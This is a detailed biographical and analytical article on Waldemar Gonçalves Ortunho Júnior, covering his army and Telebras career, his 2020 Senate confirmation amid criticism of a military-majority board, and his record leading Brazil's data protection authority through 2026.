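# Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, first head of Brazil's data protection authority

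## Army engineer and president of Telebras

Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior is a retired Brazilian army colonel and electronic engineer. He was president of Telebras, the state telecommunications company, for almost two years before becoming the first head of the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, which he led from 6 November 2020 to November 2026. The ANPD interprets and enforces privacy law for a country of more than 200 million people. Ortunho publicly argued that it should also regulate artificial intelligence.

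The ANPD's work is based on the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (LGPD), the general data protection law, which Brazil enacted as Law 13,709 in August 2018. It governs how individuals, companies and public bodies may handle personal data. In *Ato do Presidente Nº 10, de 2020* (Senado Federal, 2020), the Senate's internal privacy policy, the president of the Senate wrote that the law is meant to protect freedom, privacy and the free development of the person. The ANPD began as the National Data Protection Authority, a body within the Presidency of the Republic, and has been the National Data Protection Agency since 2025. A board of five directors makes its decisions jointly. According to *Parecer (SF) Nº 13, de 2020* (Gurgacz, 2020), a senator's report on Ortunho's nomination, directors normally serve four years, but the first five received terms of two to six years so that they would be replaced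 gradually. The director-president heads the ANPD and represents it. Ortunho held that post with the longest of the five terms, but he shared the board's decisions with the other four directors.

### Training and army posts

Most accounts of Ortunho's career come from him or from his employers. The Senate report is the best source for dates, although Gurgacz, who wrote it, also had a written statement from Ortunho.

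Ortunho comes from São José do Rio Preto, in the state of São Paulo. He graduated in 1979 from the Academia Militar das Agulhas Negras, which trains Brazil's career army officers. In 1988 he earned a degree in electronic engineering from the Instituto Militar de Engenharia, the army's engineering school, and in 1993 he completed postgraduate study in electrical engineering at the University of Brasília. He earned a postgraduate qualification in pedagogy in Quito, Ecuador, in 1998.

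His army work was in communications. IAPP's *Waldemar Goncalves Ortunho Júnior*, a speaker's biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists work in the Telecommunications Directorate, where he supported the army's private radio networks, and in the radio service of the Ministry of the Army. He was also chief of the Army Telecommunications Centre and head of the telematics section (telecommunications and computing) in the army minister's office. The biography gives no dates for these posts, but the ministry jobs must fall within his first twenty years as an officer, because Brazil replaced the Ministry of the Army in 1999 with a command under a new Ministry of Defence.

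From 1996 to 1998 he was a Brazilian instructor at the Escuela Politécnica del Ejército, the Ecuadorian army's polytechnic, which explains the degree from Quito.

In 2004 he coordinated the Ministry of Communications' evaluation of broadcasting grants, the permissions that radio and television stations need. He also belonged to the group that chose Brazil's digital television standard. Of his posts before the ANPD, the ministry job came closest to a regulator's work, because the ministry was judging applications from outside parties. His other posts involved building networks, running them or teaching about them.

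### Civilian projects and teaching

By the end of 2010 Ortunho was working outside the government. IAPP lists him as coordinator of a project called Brigada Braço Forte at Instituto Cesar, a technology institute in Recife, from December 2010 to January 2013. He then coordinated telecommunications for FIFA's local organising committee. The biography places that job around "the 2014 FIFA Confederations Cups", but Brazil hosted the Confederations Cup in 2013 and the World Cup in 2014. The 2013 tournament fits his other dates better, because from February 2014 to August 2015 he was a systems engineering adviser to Ingepro, a consortium supporting Sisfron, the army's border monitoring project. His next dated post, at Telebras, began more than three years later.

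Alongside these jobs he taught at private universities and colleges in the Federal District, including UniCEUB, IESB and the Universidade Católica de Brasília. Gurgacz credited him with more than fifteen years of university teaching and IAPP with more than twenty. Neither source gives start or end dates, so the lower figure is safer.

Gurgacz wrote that Ortunho had worked for forty years in telecommunications, broadcasting and computing at the ministries of defence and communications. *Senado aprova nomes para primeira diretoria da ANPD*, a notice from the federal data-processing company Serpro, gave this as forty years of experience in information technology. Forty years before 2020 is roughly when he left the military academy, so the count includes his years as an engineering student, his time in Ecuador and his work for Instituto Cesar, FIFA and Ingepro, none of which was a job at either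 ministry.

### Telebras and its satellite

Ortunho Júnior took over Telebras in January 2019. Senator Professora Dorinha Seabra recounted the company's history at a sitting in its honour, transcribed in Senado Federal's *183ª Sessão Especial* (2025). A 1972 law authorised Telebras to bring order to a telephone system of more than 800 separate companies. It became the holding company for the state telephone operators and for Embratel, the long-distance carrier. Privatisation ended that role, and Telebras stopped operating in July 1998, keeping only a unit to manage its remaining staff. The government revived it from 2010 to carry out a national broadband plan.

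The new Telebras sells capacity to small internet providers, runs networks for government bodies and carries out federal connectivity programmes. It serves end users directly only where nobody else offers an adequate service. Hélcio Vieira Junior, the company's commercial director under Ortunho, reported in *A Telebras e o uso do SGDC*, an August 2019 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, that Telebras had a 32,000-kilometre fibre network and served 1,524 of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities.

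Telebras's other large asset is the Geostationary Satellite for Defence and Strategic Communications (SGDC). Brazil lost its national communications satellites when it sold Embratel in 1998. According to Demenicis, a lieutenant colonel, the country then had to rent capacity in the X band, the frequency range it reserves for military use, from foreign owners. A June 2012 decree set up the SGDC project to end that dependence. Visiona, a joint venture in which the aircraft maker Embraer held 51% and Telebras 49%, managed the project, and Thales Alenia Space built the first satellite in France.

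The same satellite carries civilian broadband in a second frequency range, the Ka band. Telebras (2018) described 67 beams, five ground stations and a civilian capacity of 58 gigabits per second. A year later, Vieira Junior rounded this up to 60 and said that the system could serve 50,000 sites at once, at advertised speeds of 10 to 20 megabits per second. Shared equally among 50,000 sites, 60 gigabits per second comes to 1.2 megabits per second each, so the advertised speeds depended on most sites being idle at any given moment. Satellite operators usually plan this way, but it makes the figure of 50,000 more an upper limit than a forecast.

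### The Viasat contract

Telebras made its most disputed decision about the satellite in February 2018, eleven months before Ortunho arrived, when it signed an agreement with Viasat, an American satellite company, without a competitive tender. According to a timeline from MCTIC, the ministry then responsible for science and communications, the federal audit court had suspended a tender for ground equipment in July 2016, and a public call in July 2017 for companies interested in the satellite's capacity had drawn no proposals by October. The timeline also shows that a court in the state of Amazonas suspended the Viasat agreement in March 2018 and lifted the suspension in July. The audit court accepted the deal as lawful in October 2018, with conditions, and gave its final clearance in May 2019, four months into Ortunho's presidency.

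Opponents continued their challenge after the audit court's first ruling. In a 2019 opinion published by ConJur (2023), a prosecutor summarised their case and advised against it. They argued that a state company may skip a tender only when an earlier one attracted nobody and cannot be repeated, and that the law also requires state companies to split large contracts into parts. They said Telebras had handed over its whole core activity, indirectly privatising the satellite without permission from Congress. They also called Viasat's Brazilian subsidiary a shell company.

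Ortunho defended the partnership on 6 May 2019 in a joint press release, which TMCnet carried as *Viasat and Telebras Bring High-Speed Internet to approximately 900,000 Students* (2019). Telebras managed, operated and sold the satellite's capacity, while Viasat supplied ground equipment and services. Ortunho said that the partnership would strengthen Telebras as a strategic government company and improve the lives of millions of Brazilians without a connection. He called the satellite "a state project" that was "reinforcing national sovereignty". Opponents also appealed to sovereignty, complaining that the contract gave it away. The two sides disagreed over whether the state keeps control of a satellite when a foreign partner supplies the equipment on the ground.

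In August 2019, deputies in Congress asked what prevented Telebras from running the commercial service itself, and whether its management would want to if the obstacles were removed. Vieira Junior replied in writing that all the legal obstacles had been overcome. His answer covered the lawsuits but not the question of operating without Viasat.

### Results in 2019 and 2020

In the month Ortunho took office, a dam belonging to the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, in Minas Gerais. Telebras and Viasat installed 22 satellite antennas there in less than a week, and rescue teams, police, hospitals and families used the service free of charge. TMCnet put the total traffic at more than 300 gigabytes.

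The larger job was GESAC, a federal programme that gives free internet access to schools, health posts, indigenous villages and border posts. In May 2019 the satellite was serving about 900,000 students in nearly 3,000 public schools, plus several hundred other sites, mostly in the north and northeast. By 20 August, Vieira Junior reported, Telebras had installed 9,127 satellite terminals and was reaching more than two million students in rural schools. It had added more than 5,000 sites in three and a half months, and at that pace could reach the programme's goal of about 15,000 by the end of 2019. According to Telebras (2023), the total passed 21,000 during 2022, about two years after Ortunho left, and the government had by then contracted 25,000.

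His own contribution is harder to judge. The satellite, the programme and the Viasat agreement all predated him, and the first town, Pacaraima on the Venezuelan border, was connected in March 2018. The fast growth came during his presidency, after the courts had stopped blocking the contract. Vieira Junior showed the deputies a prize for financial performance, but it was for the 2018 accounts, so it is not evidence either way.

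The federal budget law for 2020 classed Telebras as a state company dependent on the Treasury (Telebras, 2025), a status for companies that need public money to cover wages, running costs or investment. Ortunho was president when the classification took effect, but the government and Congress made that decision, so it is an imperfect measure of his management. Telebras was still trying to leave that status in December 2025, when its president, André Leandro Magalhães, spoke at the Senate sitting.

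Telebras was also on the federal government's list of companies to privatise. Brasil de Fato reported that the FNDC, a media-policy group, warned that a sale would deprive the state of its fibre network and a satellite essential to national security, and could expose government information. Ortunho's talk of a strategic state company fits awkwardly with a plan to sell it, though he was discussing the satellite and Viasat, not a sale. The sale didn't happen. Dorinha Seabra told the Senate in 2025 that privatisation had been the intention but that policy had since reversed.

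Ortunho was still president of Telebras on 2 November 2020, when MercoPress' *More military appointments in Brazil including the Data Protection Regulations* (2020) reported his move to the ANPD. In testimony in Senado Federal (2023), he said the ANPD's first board was appointed on 6 November 2020.

### What the career had to do with privacy

Ortunho arrived at the ANPD knowing how communications networks work and how the federal government runs. At Telebras he had gained experience managing a public body under outside oversight. The audit court examined the Viasat deal and, according to a list by Tribunal de Contas da União, also ruled in 2019 on possible irregularities in the hiring of Visiona for a second satellite. In slides for an industry meeting that June, Telebras (2019) reminded its audience that a public administrator may do only what the law authorises, whereas a private one may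 do anything the law doesn't forbid.

Neither the Senate report nor the IAPP biography lists a course, certificate, publication or post in data protection for him before 2020. His work on secure military and government communications was relevant to one part of the LGPD, the duty to protect personal data from leaks and intruders. Much of the law covers other questions, such as when an organisation may use someone's data and what that person can demand from the organisation, and none of his listed jobs dealt with these.

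Two of his future colleagues already had a background in data protection. According to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 8ª Reunião* (2020), the agenda with the reports on the nominees, Arthur Pereira Sabbat had completed seven courses on the LGPD and earned a privacy certificate in May 2020. Sabbat was also a career army communications officer, so a military career did not rule out training in the subject. Miriam Wimmer, a lawyer, had represented the Ministry of Communications in the government's discussions of a draft data protection law and had held an IAPP certificate since 2018. The IAPP lists two appearances by Ortunho, one in 2025 and one in 2026.

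## Nomination and Senate confirmation in 2020

In October 2020, President Jair Bolsonaro nominated all five members of the ANPD's first board, each of whom needed Senate approval. A Senate committee questions a nominee in public and then votes in secret. The full Senate then votes, also in secret, and the president can make the appointment only if it approves. The ANPD nominations went to the Committee on Infrastructure Services, which handles telecommunications and its regulators.

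Article 55-D of the LGPD sets four conditions for a director: Brazilian nationality, an unblemished reputation, a university education and high standing in the field of the post. The president chooses within those limits. In 2019, Congress had tried to restrict the president's choice at the regulatory agencies by giving civil society a part in drawing up shortlists of three candidates. Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, which his office argued restricted the president's constitutional powers, according to the news site Congresso em Foco. The ANPD was not formally a regulatory agency, so the shortlists might not have applied to it even without the veto.

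### From nomination to appointment

Bolsonaro proposed Ortunho on Thursday 15 October. Presidência da República's *Mensagem (SF) N° 72, de 2020* (2020) submitted his name to the Senate for a six-year term. A minister signed the covering letter on Friday, and Senator Acir Gurgacz's report on the nominee was logged on Saturday, according to the Senado Federal agenda for the committee meeting.

Gurgacz had about a day to prepare his report, which is short. He recorded Ortunho's declarations that he had no relatives working in connected fields, had never owned or managed a company or non-governmental organisation, had his taxes in order and was not a party to any lawsuit. Gurgacz found that Ortunho met the legal requirements and concluded that the committee had enough information to decide. The report was favourable, although Gurgacz belonged to the PDT, a party opposed to Bolsonaro.

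The committee approved Ortunho by 13 votes to 1 on Monday 19 October, and the full Senate confirmed him the next day by 39 votes to 5, with one abstention. His nomination was the first of sixteen on the day's list and needed only a simple majority. While the vote was open, senators discussed the boundaries of a park in Santa Catarina and vacancies at other agencies, and none spoke about Ortunho, according to the transcript (Senado Federal, *93ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária*, 2020).

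Bolsonaro made the appointments on 6 November. The Senate's file on Miriam Wimmer, *Mensagem (SF) n° 74, de 2020* (Senado Federal, 2020), notes that hers appeared in the official gazette that day, and *Alternatives for an adequate structuring of the national data protection authority (ANPD)* (Sarlet and Rodriguez, 2023) gives the same date for Ortunho's appointment as director-president. The August 2020 decree that set out the ANPD's structure took effect only with his appointment.

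Several accounts, including Licks Legal's *President Bolsonaro appoints five Directors to govern the new ANPD*, date the appointment to 15 October instead. The magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2020) gives 16 October. The confusion probably comes from the official gazette, which published the five names in a special edition on the 15th. The law firm BMA called them appointees while explaining in the same passage that senators had yet to question them. National Law Review correctly described them at the time as nominees awaiting the Senate's approval.

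### The hearing

Ortunho's hearing was one of several that day. Marcos Rogério, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that his colleagues had questioned and voted on fifteen nominees to various agencies between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. without a break. That is an average of 32 minutes per nominee. The electronic ballot for the ANPD and civil aviation nominees was open from 9:38 a.m. to 2:34 p.m., while hearings were still going on.

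The Senate's news agency published the fullest account of Ortunho's remarks, which ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, republished. He argued that the rules implementing the LGPD had to keep up with this century's changes and internet use so Brazil would not fall behind in innovation. He also said that the ANPD should not interrupt "the use of the data, but ensure that it is shared responsibly". The agency reported no questions to him. In both remarks, he presented data protection as a condition for using data rather than a barrier to it. Neither remark addresses how the ANPD would deal with the government that had nominated him.

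Senators didn't press the nominees on their military background, according to Congresso em Foco, and two senators defended it. Carlos Viana said that the ANPD was part of a much larger context of national defence and that he looked favourably on having three military men on the board. Esperidião Amin, who wrote the report on Arthur Pereira Sabbat, said the nominees' military careers were suited to intelligence work. He added that no country had built up expertise in data protection without going through the armed forces.

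Their case is strongest on security, which is only one part of the LGPD. Amin's reference to intelligence work probably reassured few of the critics.

### The first board

Of the five directors, two worked at Telebras, one at the Presidency's Institutional Security Office and one at the Ministry of Communications. Only Nairane Farias Rabelo Leitão came from the private sector. The table combines the Senate results that Serpro published with the nominees' posts and terms.

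| Director | Post when nominated | Military background | First term | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior | President of Telebras | Yes | 6 years | 39 to 5, 1 abstention |
| Arthur Pereira Sabbat | Director of information security, Institutional Security Office | Yes | 5 years | 47 to 5 |
| Joacil Basilio Rael | Data protection officer, Telebras | Yes | 4 years | 38 to 5, 1 abstention |
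| Nairane Farias Rabelo Leitão | Lawyer in private practice | No | 3 years | 38 to 3, 1 abstention |
| Miriam Wimmer | Director of telecommunications policy, Ministry of Communications | No | 2 years | 46 to 5 |

The ballots were secret, so senators' reasons for voting no are unknown. The totals do not support reading the votes against Ortunho as a protest against officers. Wimmer, a civilian, also had five votes against her in the full Senate and one in the committee, and Sabbat, a colonel, received the most votes in favour.

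The first terms were staggered, with one seat opening each November from 2022 to 2026, so no president could replace the whole board at once. Bolsonaro gave the three longest terms to the three officers. If all three served in full, they would hold a majority until November 2024. Bolsonaro's own term ended in December 2022, almost four years before Ortunho's. Ortunho outlasted the government that chose him because Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. A second Bolsonaro term would have ended about two months after Ortunho's.

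The next president's first regular vacancies would come in November 2023, 2024 and 2025. If every director served a full term, the new president's appointees could not form a majority until November 2025. Staggering the terms therefore protected the board from a sudden change of government, but it also prolonged the influence of the president who had filled all the seats at the start.

### The case against a military majority

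Critics based their argument on the ANPD's power over the state. Under the August decree, its board could require public bodies to explain what personal data they processed and could regulate the sharing of sensitive data. Directors can use those powers properly only if they are able to refuse or correct the government.

There had been recent disputes of this kind. A ConJur timeline (2023) includes a government attempt in April 2020 to obtain data on millions of telecommunications customers. In June the intelligence agency Abin tried to access driving-licence data, and in July the Ministry of Justice compiled a dossier on "antifascists". The timeline lists the military nominations in the same series, which explains why they caused alarm but is not evidence that any of the three officers took part in the earlier cases.

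The argument also concerned the ANPD's position inside the Presidency, a weakness that predated Bolsonaro's government but mattered more because of his nominations. Congress had planned to make the ANPD a special autarchy, a public body with its own legal personality and more distance from the government. In 2018, President Michel Temer vetoed that part of the LGPD on the ground that Congress could not initiate the spending it involved. A provisional measure later that year created the ANPD within the Presidency instead, with no increase in expenditure.

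Andrade, Rebouças and Andrade (2023), in *A proteção de dados pessoais sob o olhar do “Grande Irmão”*, argue that a president who chooses the whole board can influence it without giving orders. They warn of a deliberately inactive authority whose directors leave the government alone. This would be hard to detect, since a new body with few staff also has innocent reasons for doing little.

Sarlet and Rodriguez add that the board also influenced the National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy, the ANPD's advisory body. The directors drew up lists of three candidates for the seats that represented civil society and labour, and the president chose from those lists. Members of Congress complained of a "double filter", because the president had also chosen the directors.

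Critics saw the three military officers on the five-member board as a further tie to the government. Data Privacy Brasil (2023), a research association, compared the board with data protection authorities in other economically advanced countries and found military members only in China and Russia. Pesquisa FAPESP put the sample at twenty countries. The survey shows that Brazil's choice was very unusual, but it can't show how the officers would behave. Much of its rhetorical force comes from grouping Brazil with two authoritarian states.

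Another complaint concerned expertise. Adriana Esper, a lawyer and professor of digital law, told Congresso em Foco that people had expected a technical board with a history in data protection, drawn from universities or the market. She counted at least sixty points of the LGPD that still needed regulation. Her criticism fits Ortunho, who had no background in data protection, better than it fits the other two military officers, Sabbat and Rael. Specialists had expected Sabbat, like Wimmer, to be on the list, and Rael was already working as a data protection officer.

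Elson José da Silva, who led a union of career staff at the federal regulatory agencies, objected to military appointments at all of them. He thought officers would be more useful in ministries and that the agencies should promote their own specialists. The second argument applied less to the ANPD, which had no career staff to promote.

On 10 November, four days after the appointments, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, and the campaign organisation Access Now wrote to the European Commission, the Council of Europe and the Global Privacy Assembly. In *CDR e Access Now enviam carta-denúncia para Comissão Europeia, Conselho da Europa*, the coalition said it had warned them about the risks of military directors and had raised the issue of Brazil's compliance with international standards. The European Commission decides whether another country protects personal data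 well enough for it to flow there freely from the European Union, taking the regulator's independence into account.

### The defence and the text of the law

Supporters could answer that the nominees met the legal requirements. Article 55-D does not exclude officers, and Ortunho's nationality, degrees and declarations were easy to check. Whether he met the fourth requirement, high standing in the ANPD's field, is less clear. Gurgacz's report said he did, citing his long professional and teaching experience, but mentioned no work on data protection. He easily qualified if the field is communications and computing, but if it is data protection, the report offers no evidence for its conclusion. The law leaves that judgement to the president and the Senate, and the Senate accepted the broader reading.

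While the Senate was voting on Ortunho, Marcos Rogério explained the value of fixed terms. Other agencies had been relying on substitute directors, staff members who were promoted for 120 days and then returned to their old posts. He said a substitute who disagreed with the leadership might return to a lower post. Ortunho did not face that pressure because he had a six-year term and did not need the government to renew it in the meantime. Fixed terms are better than temporary substitutions, though they do not change the sympathies a director brings to the job.

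Supporters could also point to Article 55-B, which gave the ANPD technical and decision-making autonomy even while it belonged to the Presidency. The OECD considered this insufficient, and in October 2020 it recommended that Brazil amend the law to make the authority fully independent from the start and to have appointments follow transparent rules based on technical expertise. The ANPD also had no assets of its own and had to begin work without additional money, which made its autonomy less useful. The government made it a special autarchy in 2022, which dealt with part of this objection.

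Experience elsewhere in Latin America suggests that formal separation is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. Uruguay's data protection unit is part of the central government, yet the European Commission recognised the country's protection as adequate in 2012. People from civil society there still suspected political filters in the unit's investigations of public bodies. In Argentina, researchers from Brazil's Consumer Protection Institute found no record of a sanction against a public body for misusing personal data between 2001 and May 2019. Sarlet and Rodriguez argue from these cases that independence also depends on how an authority works in practice.

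The last defence was that the other four directors could outvote Ortunho. This limited his power much more than that of the officers as a group, who had enough votes to win whenever they agreed. No one could know in 2020 whether they would vote together, and a shared military background is weak evidence that they would.

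## Six years in charge of the ANPD

Ortunho's board started work in November 2020 with 36 posts and no new money. The government assembled the posts from existing positions, and other public bodies lent all the staff. By October 2026 the ANPD had 412 people, had become one of Brazil's regulatory agencies, and had a second law to enforce, on children's online safety. It had finished only eight of the 36 sanctioning proceedings it had opened.

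### From 36 posts to 412 staff

The ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) describes how the agency gained its independence in stages. At first the Presidency supplied its budget and administration. In June 2022 Bolsonaro's government made it a special autarchy through a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. Congress passed the law that October. In January 2023 Lula's new government attached the ANPD to the Ministry of Justice, which took over the administrative support.

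The largest change came on 17 September 2025, when another provisional measure turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency. A decree issued the same day put it in charge of enforcing the new Digital ECA, which sets duties for online platforms on age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising aimed at children. Congress confirmed the agency status in February 2026 through Law 15,352. The change lengthened directors' normal terms from four to five years and created 200 posts for data protection specialists, the first permanent career track specific to the ANPD.

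| Date | Legal status | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Body within the Presidency | 36 posts |
| December 2021 | Body within the Presidency | About 50 |
| October 2023 | Special autarchy | 119, all on loan |
| October 2026 | Regulatory agency | 412 |

Ortunho complained about understaffing at Senate hearings in 2021 and 2023. He gave his fullest account at the second hearing, transcribed in Senado Federal's *40ª Reunião da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura* (2023). He said that the British data protection authority had more than 900 workers for 70 million people, while the ANPD had 119. That is about 13 workers per million inhabitants in the United Kingdom and 0.6 in Brazil. The British authority also handles freedom of information, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but not enough to matter.

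Enforcement was especially short of staff. Four people monitored the whole economy, three or four handled sanctions and four dealt with security incidents. The ANPD had by then received 2,647 petitions and complaints and 730 reports of incidents. Because Ortunho had no senior positions to offer, staff left for better jobs once the ANPD had trained them. He was about to lose his communications adviser and an enforcement coordinator, and had tried and failed to borrow an internal auditor from elsewhere in government. He asked for a permanent career and for 81 management posts, which he said would cost little.

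He got much of this, but late. The government authorised 213 temporary contracts in 2024, and the ANPD expected those recruits only in 2026. *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that of the 412 people working there in October 2026, 171 were temporary and 188 were on loan. Brazil then had about two data protection staff per million inhabitants, roughly a sixth of the British rate Ortunho had quoted. The first competition for permanent staff came after he left. On 1 December, *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas* (Gullino, 2026) reported that the ANPD had confirmed the examining body and that exams would follow in 2027.

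Larger fines would not have paid for more staff, because the money goes to a federal fund for collective rights. Patrícia Peck Pinheiro, a lawyer from the São Paulo bar, pointed this out at the 2021 hearing and suggested that Congress find a way to direct some of the money to the ANPD.

### Responsive regulation

With so few people, the ANPD could not have punished every breach, but Ortunho also defended leniency on principle. He told the Senate in 2023 that the ANPD practised responsive regulation, which means trying to bring an organisation back within the law before punishing it. Staff use complaints to decide where to look, publish guidance, and then talk to the organisation about what it must correct. If the talks stop producing results, the ANPD opens a sanctioning proceeding, which can end in a warning, a fine or a temporary ban on using the data.

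He argued that fines often fail. He said other Brazilian regulators oversaw companies that owed more in fines than they were worth. He had told senators in 2021 that public bodies received the same treatment as private ones, except that fining public bodies made no sense because it only moved money from one pocket to another.

His example was WhatsApp's 2021 announcement that it would share data with Facebook, its parent company. The ANPD asked the companies what legal basis they had for the sharing. It then brought in the federal prosecutors, the consumer protection secretariat and the competition authority, so that the four public bodies could negotiate together. Ortunho said this suited the companies too, because they did not have to have the same conversation four times. By his account, Facebook eventually changed its platform worldwide to meet one of Brazil's transparency demands.

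If his account is right, this was a real concession for a new authority to obtain, but a limited one. Better transparency lets users know what happens to their data without stopping the sharing, and the ANPD was still examining the sharing itself in October 2023, more than two years after the talks began. The approach depends on the authority knowing when to end negotiations. Ortunho's test was whether the company was honest and willing to comply, which gives a company good reason to stay polite and move slowly.

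The ANPD could not impose sanctions until 1 August 2021, which left it few options in the early months of the WhatsApp case.

### The leak of 220 million people's data

The ANPD's first large security case also came before it could punish anyone. In January 2021 the security company PSafe found a criminal selling the personal data of 223 million Brazilians, more than the country's population. The Senate discussed the case at a hearing on 15 December that year, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 19ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação* (2021).

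Ortunho said the ANPD had learned of the leak from the press on 19 January, when it had fewer than 20 staff. Emilio Simoni, PSafe's head of security, said his company had alerted the ANPD as soon as it verified samples of the data. Both said the ANPD reacted quickly. It notified the Federal Police and asked Brazil's internet security bodies to help find out which organisations had lost the data.

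A member of the public asked who had leaked it. Ortunho answered that the police had traced two criminals who held the data, one in Uberlândia and one in Petrolina, and had seized four terabytes, which experts were still examining. The ANPD's task was to find the organisations that had failed to protect the data, and he said it still did not know which they were. He thought the collection came from several leaks over many years, which would make the sources hard to identify.

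Carlos Bruno Ferreira da Silva, a federal prosecutor at the hearing, thought the vehicle records in the collection were a sign that data had come from public databases. Simoni said that PSafe could confirm the data were genuine but not where they came from. If the prosecutor was right, the ANPD would have had to investigate the state while the agency was still part of the Presidency.

Ortunho also told senators that leaks would always happen and that preventing them was not the ANPD's job. He was right about the law, which makes whoever holds data responsible for protecting it. He urged organisations to collect less data and to encrypt what they kept, so that it would be useless to thieves.

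### Cases and rules, 2020 to 2026

In October 2023, Ortunho told senators about nine sanctioning proceedings. Three years later, the total since 2020 had reached 36, of which eight had ended and 28 were pending. Queiroz took these figures from the ANPD's anniversary report and used them to question how effective its enforcement had been.

The total includes very different cases. The ANPD opened 21 of the proceedings, 58.3% of the six-year total, because organisations did not answer its requests. It had checked whether 56 public bodies and companies had appointed a data protection officer and given people a way to contact them. Of these, 27 corrected everything, eight received notices to do so, and the remaining 21 did not respond.

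If none of the 21 cases has ended, all eight finished cases come from the other 15, and the ANPD has completed 53% of its more substantial cases. But if two of the eight were about data protection officers, for example, that share would fall to 40%. Setting the 21 aside therefore improves the ANPD's record, but the record is still not good. It also leaves only 15 other sanctioning proceedings in six years, in a country where almost every business holds personal data.

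The ANPD's pending cases included an investigation of the telephone company Claro over signs that it had shared too much customer data with Serasa, a credit bureau. The agency was also investigating the health organisation Instituto Saúde e Cidadania over an incident that exposed the data of about 500,000 patients. Another case concerned the city government of Feira de Santana, in Bahia, which had published information about more than 600 people with HIV or other health conditions. The ANPD had not yet found a violation of the law in any of these cases.

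Rule-making was slower still. By October 2026 the ANPD had finished or closed two of the 19 items on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026, was working on 16 and had not started the other. Ortunho had told senators in 2023 that a rule took six to twelve months, but three subjects he listed that day were still unfinished three years later: people's rights over their data, data sharing between public bodies, and anonymisation. In September 2026 the ANPD (2026) asked the public what to include in its agenda for 2027 and 2028, and again named people's rights among the themes.

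The delay over data sharing between public bodies is the most relevant to the fear, raised in 2020, that the board would be lenient with the state. It left the government to expand its use of shared databases without the detailed rules the ANPD had planned. But it is weak evidence of favouritism, because rules that would mainly bind private companies were also late.

Ortunho's record can reasonably be defended. The ANPD had only 119 people almost three years after it started, and the large intake of temporary staff came near the end of his term. The Digital ECA then arrived halfway through the regulatory agenda, so the ANPD had to revise its priorities. The ANPD still produced eight regulations and formal interpretations, 13 guides and 18 public consultations in six years. Responsive regulation is also meant to correct problems without a formal case, so counting sanctions leaves out its successes.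 In the check on data protection officers, 27 of the 56 organisations complied fully without a formal case.

Queiroz accepted that the approach can work without fines, but reasonably argued that the ANPD then needs to show how many organisations have changed their practices. The check on 56 organisations gives such a figure for one simple duty, but the ANPD would need similar figures for harder ones before anyone could call the approach a success. Supporters of the approach put more weight on the future. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, argued that agency status gave the ANPD more capacity to enforce the law and made data protection a permanent public policy.

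### The TikTok fine

The first stage of the ANPD's largest case under Ortunho ended in August 2026, less than three months before he left. On 25 August the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for mishandling the data of children and adolescents. It also ordered the company to delete the unlawfully collected data.

The investigation covered TikTok's feed, which anyone could watch without an account, and the version that requires an account. In the feed without an account, the ANPD found that ByteDance had processed children's data without a valid legal ground and had failed to take steps to prevent it. It found the same two violations in the version with an account, where ByteDance had processed children's data to register them and had not effectively stopped them from signing up. The fifth violation, which covered both versions, was that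 the company could not show that its protective measures worked.

The fine could reach R$153.7 million only because it covered several infractions. As Ortunho had told the Senate in 2023, a fine under the LGPD can reach 2% of a company's turnover in the previous year, up to R$50 million per infraction. Three infractions could therefore bring at most R$150 million, while the five in this case allowed up to R$250 million. The ANPD imposed about 61% of that theoretical maximum, an average of R$30.7 million per infraction.

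Press accounts differed on which law ByteDance had broken. The summary of *‘Nosso trabalho é técnico’, diz presidente da ANPD sobre multa milionária* (Panho, 2026) attributed the fine to the Digital ECA. In its statement, the ANPD based all five violations on the LGPD and said that the penalty concerned past conduct. The Digital ECA came into the case through a separate plan for future compliance. ByteDance had promised to give users under 16 the strictest privacy settings, which only a parent or guardian could relax, and to remove advertising from the version of TikTok that works without an account. The board approved the plan on condition that TikTok also met the new law's age-verification requirements.

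The ANPD's enforcement department, not Ortunho or the board, issued the fine. Ortunho publicly defended it the day it was announced, saying "our work is technical". ByteDance still had ten working days to appeal to the board he headed, so he was defending a decision he might soon have to review.

The case had taken a long time. In October 2023 Ortunho told senators to expect a decision soon about a large company that could not tell whether its users were children. He did not name the company, though the description fits TikTok. The enforcement department set out the irregularities in a technical note in 2024. In November 2026 the ANPD was still checking whether ByteDance had carried out its orders, and Queiroz noted that the anniversary report did not make clear whether ByteDance had paid.

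### Discord and the charge of censorship

On 12 August 2026, two weeks before the TikTok fine, the ANPD suspended live broadcasts in Brazil on Discord, a chat platform popular with video game players. This was far more disputed than the fine, which punished a company for what it had done. The suspension took a means of communication away from users, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

Legal specialists told the newspaper Folha that the ANPD had authority to supervise Discord but that this order was open to challenge (Moraes, 2026, *ANPD tem poder para fiscalizar Discord, mas competências ainda são discutíveis*). Discord challenged the order and complained that the ANPD had changed its criterion after imposing the suspension (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Discord diz que ANPD mudou critério usado para suspender lives*). Discord and the ANPD disagreed mainly over end-to-end encryption, which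 prevents anyone outside a conversation, including the platform, from seeing its content.

Discord said it had obeyed the order, but it appealed against the suspension as disproportionate and proposed a compliance plan instead (Maffi, 2026, *Discord recorre da suspensão de lives pela ANPD*). The proposal was awkward for the ANPD to refuse, because Ortunho had spent years arguing that regulators should correct companies before punishing them, and the board had just approved such a plan for TikTok. A serious and immediate danger to children would justify acting first and negotiating later, so the strength of the ANPD's case depends on how serious the danger was.

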